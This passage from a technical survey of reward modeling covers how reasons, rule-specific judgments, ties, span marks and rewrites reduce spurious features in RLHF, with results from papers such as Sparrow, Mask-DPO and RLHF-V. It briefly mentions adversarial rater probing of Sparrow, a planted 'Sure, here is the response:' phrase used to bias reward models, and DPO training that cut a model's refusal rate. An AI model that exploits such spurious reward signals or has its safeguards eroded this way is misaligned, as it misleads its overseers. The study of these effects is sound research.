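The reward splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥ · θ and r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r∥ alone, so the part along the reason has to account for the preference. The strict version of the method also adds a penalty of (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))², which pushes r⊥ to be equal for the two runs, and a term that keeps r∥ from becoming the whole reward. The looser version lets r⊥ differ between the runs but trains r∥ to favour the preferred run by more than r⊥ does.

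These are the accuracies after the colour swap, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Pairs with a reason | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only, one task at a time | 0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Preferences only, both tasks together | 0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reason as an additional training target | 100% | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 25% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
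| ReCouPLe, strict version | 50% | 76.7% | 94.7% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 100% | 82.0% | 94.0% |

With the original colours, every method trained on a full set of labels scored at least 94%, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown little difference between them. Most of the benefit of including reasons remained when only a quarter of the pairs had them. Training with reasons for half the pairs gave slightly worse results on picking than training with reasons for a quarter, which suggests that gaps of a point or two are noise.

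Collecting reasons was not enough on its own. The method in the third row used the same reasons as ReCouPLe, with an extra loss that rewarded the model for recognising them, and it gained almost nothing. ReCouPLe's improvement came from stopping the rest of the representation from explaining the preference. When Hwang and colleagues removed the consistency penalty on that part, average accuracy after the swap dropped from 87.2% to 72.6%.

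Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. On picking, 200 pairs per task with reasons gave 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for 2,000 pairs per task without them. On placing, the results were similar, at 74.7% with reasons and 76.7% without.

The method has a gap that the cube experiment partly hides. The reason enters training as a direction in space, and nothing in the loss ties that direction to size. If the larger cube were red in every task, the encoder could satisfy the loss by encoding "red" along the direction for "larger". This is harder when the larger cube is red in one task and blue in another, because both tasks use the same direction. The reason therefore works partly by grouping comparisons that belong together.

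The results with camera images fit this account. ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking after the swap was 70.7% with two tasks and 96.0% with four, compared with 16.7% and 53.3% for models trained without reasons. At 16.7%, the model chose the wrong cube five times out of six, presumably by following the colour. The pattern was weaker when the robot received the cubes' sizes and colours directly. With four tasks, the strict version was ahead by only seven points on picking and behind by five on pulling.

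A script supplied all of these reasons, and they were always true. In a harder set of tasks, with four or five possible reasons each, a program chose the reason from the parts of the true reward that differed between the two runs. The looser version did best there, scoring 79.3% and 90.0% after a swap of background colours, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% for preferences alone. Human reasons would be less dependable. For example, the crowdworkers who marked irrelevant answers as factually wrong would have given "factual error" as their reason. Even a true reason may leave out something essential. In the feeding task, "the spoon was nearer the mouth" names the right feature but doesn't say that a spoon behind the head doesn't count.

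### Asking about one rule at a time

A company can also narrow the referent by telling raters beforehand what to judge. DeepMind did this for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Raters saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then said whether it had. A reward model learned to estimate the probability that the chatbot had broken a given rule in a given dialogue. The raters' answers showed which rule they were judging but not where the chatbot had broken it, because a violation anywhere in the dialogue counted.

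To see what the specific rules added, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 dialogues and had two raters check each one against every specific harm rule and against a general rule not to say anything harmful. They counted a dialogue as harmful under the specific rules if it broke any of them. The raters agreed more about whether a dialogue was harmful when they had considered particular harms. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement from the annotator study, was 0.53 for the specific rules combined and 0.37 for the general rule.

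Naming the rule also improved the reward model. The researchers trained two classifiers on the same dialogues and ratings, one to judge each rule separately and the other to predict only whether a dialogue had broken any rule. The chance of ranking a random violation above a random harmless dialogue was 0.85 for the classifier with rules and 0.77 for the one without. With half of the training data, the classifier with rules still reached 0.81. One classifier produced "Yes" or "No" as text and the other had a new output layer, which may have affected the scores, but naming the rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

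Like the lawyers' rubrics, Sparrow's rules had gaps. When raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 dialogues contained a kind of harm that no specific rule mentioned. Sparrow's training also used a second reward model, trained on ordinary choices between whole responses. Many of the people who made those choices had never worked with the rules, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that they sometimes preferred responses that broke the rules.

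### Ties and factored representations

A reason identifies what a preference is about. A reward model can also learn which features are irrelevant by training on ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in a spurious feature, such as the same Suez history with and without the harmless caveat. Each response in a tie is labeled the winner half the time.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out what this does under DPO. Let m be the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. Averaged over both possible winners, the loss is

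−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. Training therefore pushes the model towards indifference, with a force proportional to tanh(m/2). The force is 0.46 of its maximum when m = 1, 0.91 when m = 3, and zero when the model is already indifferent.

As in the caveat example, more ordinary comparisons from the same source would not help. A reward model gives weight to a spurious feature either because the feature predicts the winner directly or because it correlates with differences that matter, and the model attributes some of their effect to it. Neither happens with ties, because they have no consistent winner and no difference in quality for the feature to correlate with.

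A tie has no effect where the model is already indifferent, so Moya and colleagues choose the ties with the largest m in either direction, which they can find just by running the model. In one test, a small Llama model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were positively correlated with quality in training and negatively correlated with it in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second test, safe answers had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

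To make a tie, someone has to suspect a feature and be able to change it without changing the quality of the response. Doing this is easy for emojis but hard for vagueness. They also have to decide that the feature shouldn't count. Labeling a list and a paragraph as a tie, for example, would overrule the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues who preferred the list.

Causal factoring requires neither reasons for the preferences nor a list of features suspected of misleading the reward model. CausalRM, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divides the reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. Training adjusts a second network to predict the preference from the other part, and adjusts the representation to make those predictions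 fail. One additional loss term limits how much information the part used for the reward can carry, and another ensures that the two parts together still describe the response. CausalRM raised accuracy on unfamiliar dialogue datasets from 59.7% to 62.3%.

In the most direct test, the researchers planted a spurious feature by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the result. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Compared with training on clean data, training on the altered data lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue by 11.4 points, but lowered CausalRM's by only 1.7 points.

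The reason this works is not obvious. The planted phrase predicted the winner in training, so the second network could have used it, and the pressure to make that network fail should push information about the phrase into the part that sets the reward. Nothing in the preference labels marks the phrase as a coincidence. The limit on information may favour broader signs of quality over a single phrase, but this tendency of the training method doesn't guarantee the same result for other features. The test was also milder than the colour swap, because the phrase stopped predicting the winner without starting to predict the loser.

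## Marking errors sentence by sentence in long answers

Sparrow's raters recorded which rule a dialogue had broken but not where. Translation researchers had earlier asked people to mark where a text was wrong without saying why. For *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, mostly translation students, review machine translations of TED talks from English into German. They marked the wrong words in some sentences and corrected others. Correcting took about five times as long, but both kinds of feedback improved the translation model equally, from 23.9 to 24.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Annotators agreed less on how much of a sentence was wrong when marking (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20) than when correcting (0.54). The marks still carried information, since marks placed at random brought the model only to 24.1. Their exact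 positions hardly mattered, since the model still scored 24.5 when the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked. Each annotation covered a single sentence, so its referent was already fairly narrow.

### How workers marked the answers

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had workers mark errors in longer text. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, consists of questions with more than one possible answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages containing the information needed to answer it. The researchers first trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then wrote one answer to each of 3,353 other questions, and 15 workers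 who had passed a qualification test checked these answers for three types of error.

| Type of error | Unit that gets the label | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) | 83% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Workers highlighted the exact words they judged irrelevant or factually false. But when two workers checked the same 300 answers, they seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, so Wu and colleagues widened the labels to the units in the table. People who mark errors in translations also disagree about where errors begin and end. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the overlap between human annotators' spans had an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical spans.

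Even the wider labels are less reliable than the agreement percentages suggest. Three-quarters of the answers lacked some information, so two workers who each marked 75% of answers incomplete at random would still agree 62.5% of the time.

Workers recorded missing information for the whole answer because an omission has no words to highlight. They pointed to the passage sentences that the answer should have used and wrote a corrected answer. By design, they checked facts only in text that they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a false statement about the wrong topic counted only as irrelevant.

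For comparison, the same workers read four answers to each question and chose the better one in each of the six possible pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question, so marking one answer in detail took about as long as making six choices among four answers. A company could therefore collect the locations and types of errors for about the price of ordinary preferences. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

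### From marks to rewards

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers that no worker has seen, so Wu and colleagues trained three reward models to predict the marks. The relevance model takes the question and answer as input and gives each sub-sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. The factuality model scores each sentence in the same way, but also takes the passages as input. The completeness model, trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, gives the whole answer a single score.

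A formula combines these outputs into a reward for each token t:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1(t = T_jk) · w_k · R_k(j) − β · log [P(t) / P₀(t)].

Here k runs over the three reward models and j over the segments that model k scores. R_k(j) is the score of segment j, w_k is the weight of model k, and T_jk is the position of the segment's last token. The factor 1(t = T_jk) equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so each segment's reward is given at its last token. In the final term, P(t) and P₀(t) are the probabilities that the current policy and the original model give to token t. This term penalises drifting from the original model, which keeps the text fluent. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

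Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened, and the policy writes: "The Suez Canal opened in 1896, after ten years of digging. Egypt is also home to the pyramids." Suppose too that the reward models detect both errors and that the completeness score is 0.2. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

| Last token of | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
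| "opened in 1896," | +0.3 | | | +0.3 |
| "ten years of digging." | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.2 |
| "home to the pyramids." | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.26 |

Every other token gets zero.

PPO then turns these rewards into advantages. A token's advantage depends only on rewards from that token onwards, so the penalty for the wrong date doesn't affect the later sentence about the pyramids. Within the first sentence, the penalty is less precise. It is applied at the end of "digging", and PPO passes it back to earlier tokens, weakening it at each step. With λ = 0.95, as Wu and colleagues used, an unexpected penalty reaches a token ten places earlier at about 60% of its strength. The harmless words about digging therefore get at least as much of the penalty as "1896" does.

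### Fewer errors, but a close overall verdict

Workers compared the resulting policy's answers to 200 test questions with those of a policy trained on the pairwise preferences. The policy trained on marks made fewer errors of all three types. Its answer was more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition more common than before reinforcement learning.

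The overall verdict was closer. Workers preferred the answer from the policy trained on marks in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the preference policy's answer in 24.5% (49 wins), and called the other 45% ties. Tossing a coin 110 times would give a split at least that uneven nearly 30% of the time. The lead on completeness, 39 wins to 19, is much less likely to be chance. Still, the preference policy had trained on this kind of overall judgement, so even a draw would count in favour of marks.

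Overall preferences were also hard to predict. The preference reward model picked the human choice in only 57.2% of pairs, while the completeness model was right in 70.9%. Wu and colleagues see this as evidence that judging a whole answer is more ambiguous than judging one quality. But the two models' labels came from different sources. People made the preference choices, while a program decided which answer in each completeness pair was better by comparing the passage sentences each answer drew on with those behind the worker's corrected version. A fixed rule is more consistent than 15 people, which alone would make its labels easier to predict.

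Of the other two reward models, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. In the factuality model's training data, 68% of sentences had no error, so always predicting "no error" on similar data would come within ten points of the model's accuracy. The relevance model made most of its mistakes on background information, which workers also treated inconsistently.

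### Removing one reward at a time

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three rewards missing. The first two score columns below give the share of segments in which the reward models detected no error, and the third gives the average completeness score. These scores measure how the policies responded to their rewards, not what people thought of the answers.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
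|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

(The paper gives no unit for length, but it must be tokens, since an average of 179 words would hardly fit under the 200-token limit.)

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a wrecked cruise ship, it described the whole salvage operation and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly, ignored the passages and made up facts.

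Without a relevance penalty, the formula would reward copying accurate sentences from the passages, because each sentence that the factuality model accepts adds 0.5 to the total. The relevance reward doesn't always remove this incentive. In the Suez example, the sentence about the pyramids is off-topic but true, so it adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 even before the completeness reward is counted. A comma in the middle would split it into two irrelevant sub-sentences, and its net reward would be −0.1.

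Marks don't show how much each error matters, whereas a preference at least partly does. Someone who prefers a complete answer with a digression to a short, incomplete one has weighed the digression against the missing information, although the label doesn't record how. With marks, the researchers have to choose the weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer grew from 75 to 110 tokens, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76% to 86%.

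### Does location help by itself?

The question-answering experiment can't show whether location caused the improvement. The marks changed where the feedback applied and also sorted it by type, and the completeness reward came from labels that the preference policy never had. To isolate location, the researchers would have needed a third policy, with a separate score for each type of error but only one score of each type per answer. (Highlights of passages that people like or dislike do the reverse, giving a location without an error type.)

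Their other experiment comes closer, because it involved only one type of error. GPT-2 large, an older language model, continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on human labels, scored the results from 0 to 1. In one version, the model received a single reward of 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence minus its score after.

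Suppose the toxicity score starts at 0.05 and moves to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.55 as the model adds three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.05, which add up to −0.50. The whole-text reward is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The two totals always differ by the same constant, here 0.95, because the intermediate scores cancel. The sentence rewards therefore add no information about the toxicity of the finished text, but they show how much each sentence changed it.

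Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. (Each figure is the highest score among four continuations, averaged over the prompts.) Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text, as measured by another language model. This is good evidence that tying rewards to locations in the text helps with credit assignment, but it doesn't bear directly on referent ambiguity, because nobody had to work out what a human rating was about. The continuations were also at most 48 tokens long, and the same classifier supplied both the rewards and the test scores.

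Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately, and the whole-text version ended up with a drift penalty three times as large. A larger penalty generally leaves more toxicity, so it may account for some of the gap. But sentence rewards may have allowed the smaller penalty without a loss of fluency.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on a larger model in *Mask-DPO*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers in which an AI annotator had labelled each sentence true or false. The answer with the larger share of true sentences was the winner. Ordinary DPO trains on every sentence of both answers, but Mask-DPO skips the false sentences in the winner and the true ones in the loser. Both methods used the same kind of sentence labels to choose the winners, but only Mask-DPO also used them to select which sentences to train on.

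The AI annotator that supplied the training labels rated 77.5% of sentences true with masking and 68.4% without it. Under FactScore, a separate fact-checking method, the figures were 25.6% and 23.4%, so the gap fell from nine points to two. Locating the errors helped by both measures, but the FactScore gap is a better guide to how much, because FactScore did not supply the training labels.

Results from translation suggest that marking where errors occur matters more as texts get longer. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used an AI system that marks error spans and rates their severity. They either averaged the ratings into one score per translation or gave each token its own reward. A 7-billion-parameter translation model scored 74.7 on an automatic quality measure when trained with token rewards,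 against 72.4 with the averaged score. They then used two human evaluations to compare token rewards with the AI system's ordinary whole-translation score. On short texts, with a smaller model, the two methods scored about the same. On a set that included longer passages, token rewards led by 2.3 points out of 100, and the gap was wider for the longer passages.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) uses errors marked by professional translators to train translation models. One version of the training made the marked spans less likely. Another made the whole translation less likely if it contained any error. On an automatic error score, where lower is better, training on marked spans did clearly better for English to German (2.88 against 3.16) and barely better for Chinese to English (3.97 against 3.99).

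Even a correctly marked span can contain tokens that are not mistakes. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a translator marks "disguise" in "a blessing in disguise", which the model writes as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". The mistake is "dis", because "guise" is the natural way to finish the word after "dis". Their method therefore penalises the probability of the whole span, and training determines which of its tokens become less likely.

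They also checked whether an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could replace the translators. The spans it marked matched the human ones with an F1 score of only 0.19. The model is now old, but the result is a reason for caution about the many experiments that rely on automatic marks.

### When the error types are the wrong ones

More detailed feedback can also make a reward model worse. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people. AI models scored the images on up to 12 attributes, such as brightness, distortion and whether the objects matched the prompt. One reward model learned to predict the human ratings directly, while others first predicted the attributes and then combined them into a rating.

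The direct model predicted new human ratings better than the attribute model from the same number of images, and its advantage was larger for the same annotation budget. But when people compared the images that the two models ranked highest, they preferred each model's choice about equally often (25.6% for the direct model and 24.9% for the attribute model) and were unsure in the remaining 49.5% of comparisons.

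To find out what had gone wrong, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a rule that used only three attributes: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes did better than one that learned only the rule's verdicts. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, while learning only attributes that the rule ignored made the predictions much worse. So detailed feedback helped when it covered the qualities that determined the verdict. The experiments didn't test feedback on specific parts of an image, since each attribute applied to the whole image. AI scores may also have been a poor substitute for human ones.

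Workers on QA-Feedback had instructions that defined what an ideal answer should contain, and the three types of error followed from that definition. This gave them an advantage over chatbot users, who have no such instructions.

### Larger language models

Later work has used QA-Feedback mainly to study trade-offs between goals. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) both reuse the dataset and its three types of reward model to test ways to let users control the balance between relevance, factuality and completeness. No one seems to have directly repeated the original comparison yet with new human marks on a large language model's answers.

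The closest thing to a replication is less encouraging than *Mask-DPO*. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-ran five methods for making models more accurate, some of which reward individual claims. One of them, FactAlign, uses labels for single sentences as well as whole responses. The version its developers released scored 2.7 points above its starting model on a factuality measure, but the one Amatya and colleagues trained scored 2.6 points below its own starting model. Amatya and colleagues had left out the general-purpose prompts in the original training data, and FactAlign's developers had also found no gain without those prompts. The improvement therefore can't have come from the sentence labels alone.

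When Amatya and colleagues applied all five methods to Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in the same way, none gave a substantial improvement. In biographies, web search results supported 34.3% of the FactAlign model's claims and 35.1% of the untrained model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team trained each model only once, with less computation than the original papers used, and didn't compare FactAlign with and without its sentence labels. The choice of evidence for checking claims changed the scores more than any training method. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

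## Rewriting the passages that annotators disliked

A highlighted error shows where an answer went wrong but not what it should have said. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had the model rewrite each passage that an annotator disliked. The versions of the text from before and after each rewrite then became a preference pair.

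### From highlights to rewrites

GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote two answers to each question using the source text. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". The list came from a pilot study in which three other people explained their highlights in their own words. The final dataset has 277 responses with 145 liked passages and 1,303 disliked ones, an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response.

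Annotators ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per span, so even a marked passage could have several things wrong with it. The spans also seem to have been long. The paper reports about 115,000 highlighted words, which would average 79 per span, closer to a short paragraph than a phrase.

Llama then received its own response with one annotator's highlights and reasons. Its instructions were to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right, and to keep the length about the same unless the feedback called for a different length. It could adjust nearby words to make the new text fit. A program compared successive versions and rejected any chain of versions that made several edits in one step. This produced 277 chains with 1,303 steps in total.

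### Three edits, three pairs

Suppose an annotator dislikes three of the forty sentences in the Suez history:

| Step | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The canal opened in 1896. | The canal opened in 1869. | Factually wrong |
| 2 | Egypt is also home to the pyramids. | Egypt's ruler approved the project in 1854. | Off-topic |
| 3 | The canal changed trade a lot. | The canal shortened the voyage from London to Mumbai by thousands of miles. | Lacks detail |

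Call the original a⁰ and the versions after each step a¹, a² and a³. If a response's score is the sum of its sentence scores, the 39 sentences that a⁰ and a¹ share cancel, leaving

r(a¹) − r(a⁰) = s("opened in 1869") − s("opened in 1896").

The label can therefore only be about the date. A pair made from a⁰ and a³ would have three differences, and their combined effect could be positive even if one rewrite made the history worse. With two independently written histories, the label could refer to any of eighty sentences.

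A pair of responses that differ by one edit identifies the passage the annotator disliked, but not always what was wrong with it. The third rewrite is more specific than the original but also longer, and a model could learn to prefer either property. The annotator's reason guides the rewrite but doesn't appear in the pair. Nobody checks that the rewrite is better, so if Llama had changed 1896 to 1859, training would still have favoured the new date. CH-Wang and colleagues add that intermediate versions may be worse than the original because their style or goals are inconsistent.

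In DPO, the shared text cancels exactly only up to the edit, because the probabilities of the later sentences differ slightly depending on whether they follow "1869" or "1896". *HII-DPO* (2026) describes an automatic way to build pairs of image descriptions that share an opening and diverge at one sentence.

### What highlighting costs, and whether annotators agree

Annotating a pair of responses took 455 seconds, compared with 419 seconds for only choosing the better one. Even a plain comparison was slow because the questions were hard and the answers long. Annotators could not have made about ten highlights and ticked forty boxes in the extra 36 seconds, so highlighting must have replaced some of the effort of comparing the responses. Each annotated pair of responses yielded about nine before-and-after pairs as well as the usual comparison, though CH-Wang and colleagues warn against treating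 all pairs as equally useful.

All four annotators worked on 100 of the items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on exact spans and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators were omitting faults rather than contradicting each other. Nobody had asked them to mark every fault, and they might have accepted each other's highlights if shown them.

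The annotators' highlights may differ only because each person left out some faults, but the study didn't test this by showing them each other's highlights. If that is the reason, their combined highlights would give a fuller list of what was wrong. If they instead had different tastes, the model would learn a mixture of those tastes. Either way, a highlight shows what one person objected to, but the low agreement leaves open how many others would object to the same thing.

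### How much of the gain comes from location?

CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on several kinds of pairs and compared the resulting models using Elo scores, the rating system from chess. Four people made 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge based on GPT-4 made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
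| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, imitation only | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two independent responses | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, random sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

A lead of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The model trained on all the stepwise edits should therefore beat the one trained on ordinary preference pairs 73% of the time, but the one trained on full rewrites only 53% of the time. Its lead over the preference-pair model is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points, and its lead over the full-rewrite model is not significant.

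Training Llama to imitate the full rewrites left its score almost unchanged, so better text alone can't explain the improvement. Llama had to be trained on the contrast between the rewrites and the originals. Splitting that contrast into stepwise pairs, each with a single edit, made little difference. Pairs with only the first edit were as localised as the other stepwise pairs but did much worse according to the GPT-4 judge, so a narrow contrast was not sufficient. These pairs never corrected the later faults in a response, which gave the model less variety to learn from.

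The random sample of stepwise edits gives localisation more support. Training on it worked about as well as training on the full rewrites, with about a fifth as many corrections, so each correction may have taught more when it stood alone. But every model trained on rewrites had first learned to imitate the full rewrites, so the sample was not this model's only source of corrections.

The experiment also can't show how much the highlights contributed, because Llama never rewrote responses without them. It might have found many of the same faults by rereading the source. The comparison with ordinary preference pairs has further weaknesses, since the model trained on those pairs skipped the imitation stage and had a different training objective.

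D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, separated good text from a focused contrast more directly. For 32,000 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo either revised an answer by Llama 3 8B or wrote a new one. The winner therefore came from a stronger model in both cases, but only the revisions kept much of the losing text. The best model trained on revisions gained 7.65 points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions. With the new answers, every method that contrasted winners and losers lowered the score, and only imitation raised it, by 2.45 points. (These figures are for the best of 18 checkpoints.)

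This is good evidence that related pairs are more useful for training than unrelated pairs of similar quality. It doesn't show the value of human highlights, because GPT-4 Turbo selected what to revise. The revisions were also not very local, averaging 1,108 single-character edits to the losing answer.

### Why near-identical pairs can break DPO

When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on the stepwise pairs, training sometimes failed catastrophically. DPO rewards only a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves the winner to −12 and the loser to −15. The gap has grown by 3, which lowers the loss, but the winner is 14% as likely as before.

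Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the winner's probability. They trained small models to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained the models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In one model, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training.

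A simplified example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its internal state and a vector for that token. Let the first coordinate stand for negation and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 2) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of their difference:

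(2, 0) − (3, 2) = (−1, −2).

A step of that size lowers the score of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 7, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. "No" rises five points relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" also rises four points relative to "No". The two negative words differ partly in how negative they are, so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from negation.

The effect can be serious in ordinary training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the preference pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

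Razin and colleagues recommend pairs of responses that are sufficiently different, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend pairs that differ as little as possible. Similar responses make it clearer what a label is about, but they also make DPO more likely to lower the probability of both responses. A different training objective can keep the labels clear while limiting this drop in probability, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

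D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two such objectives. APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the loser's more. Both objectives have less effect as the probabilities move away from their starting values. In the experiments by CH-Wang and colleagues, APO-down did best on validation data for every kind of rewrite. It lowers the winner's probability by design, so a controlled fall need not be harmful. The damage depends on how far the probability falls and which responses become more likely instead.

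*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in structured records extracted from text, where the right and wrong versions often differ in only a few tokens. It adds a term that raises the probability of the preferred version's tokens whenever that probability falls below a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 cut accuracy on medical messages by an average of 18 points.

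### When people write the correction themselves

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct a model's text directly. Their model, Muffin, described images and answered questions about them, and annotators replaced whatever didn't match the picture. The dataset has about 1,400 responses, which average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Wrong objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, wrong positions for 20% and wrong numbers for 17%.

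Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into the behaviour people prefer, spurious features, and random variation in wording. Correcting a response in place keeps the last two small. It also saves annotators from deciding which of two flawed descriptions is better.

Training used a version of DPO that gives the corrected segments more weight. In place of the ordinary sum of log-probabilities, a response's score is

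(1/N) × [sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens],

where γ = 5 and N is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 10 of a description's 85 tokens are in corrected segments, those tokens have 40% of the weight instead of 12%.

In a human evaluation of 146 responses, the share with invented or wrong details fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that improvement came from extra training on ordinary questions about images, which on its own lowered the rate to 65.1%. The special weighting added little, since plain DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5%, or about three more responses with errors.

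Plain DPO worked here, although it had failed on the stepwise edits. One possible reason is β, a setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the policy to its reference model. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.5, and CH-Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) found that DPO gets sharply worse as β falls. Their method degraded less because it reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected response that resemble useful behaviour in the preferred one. But the two correction studies also used different models and tasks, so β may not fully explain the difference.

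Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrections reduced errors about as much as 2,200 preference rankings from another project. That comparison favours corrections, but it can't isolate the value of knowing where the errors are, because the annotators also supplied the right text. Kreutzer and colleagues showed in their translation study that writing corrections takes much longer than marking errors.

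Later projects have collected human edits on a larger scale. For *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote feedback on chatbot responses and another edited the responses to address it. The data include edits of 14,461 responses. Early on, editors often ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought necessary. Those edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, whereas good edits to the same responses added an average of 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that deleting text is easier than writing it.

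A model trained to imitate the good edits often returned the original response unchanged. Since an edited response keeps most of the original's words, copying everything gets most of the tokens right. To counter this, Wang and colleagues built pairs that rank a good edit above either an unchanged copy or an edit that ignored the feedback.

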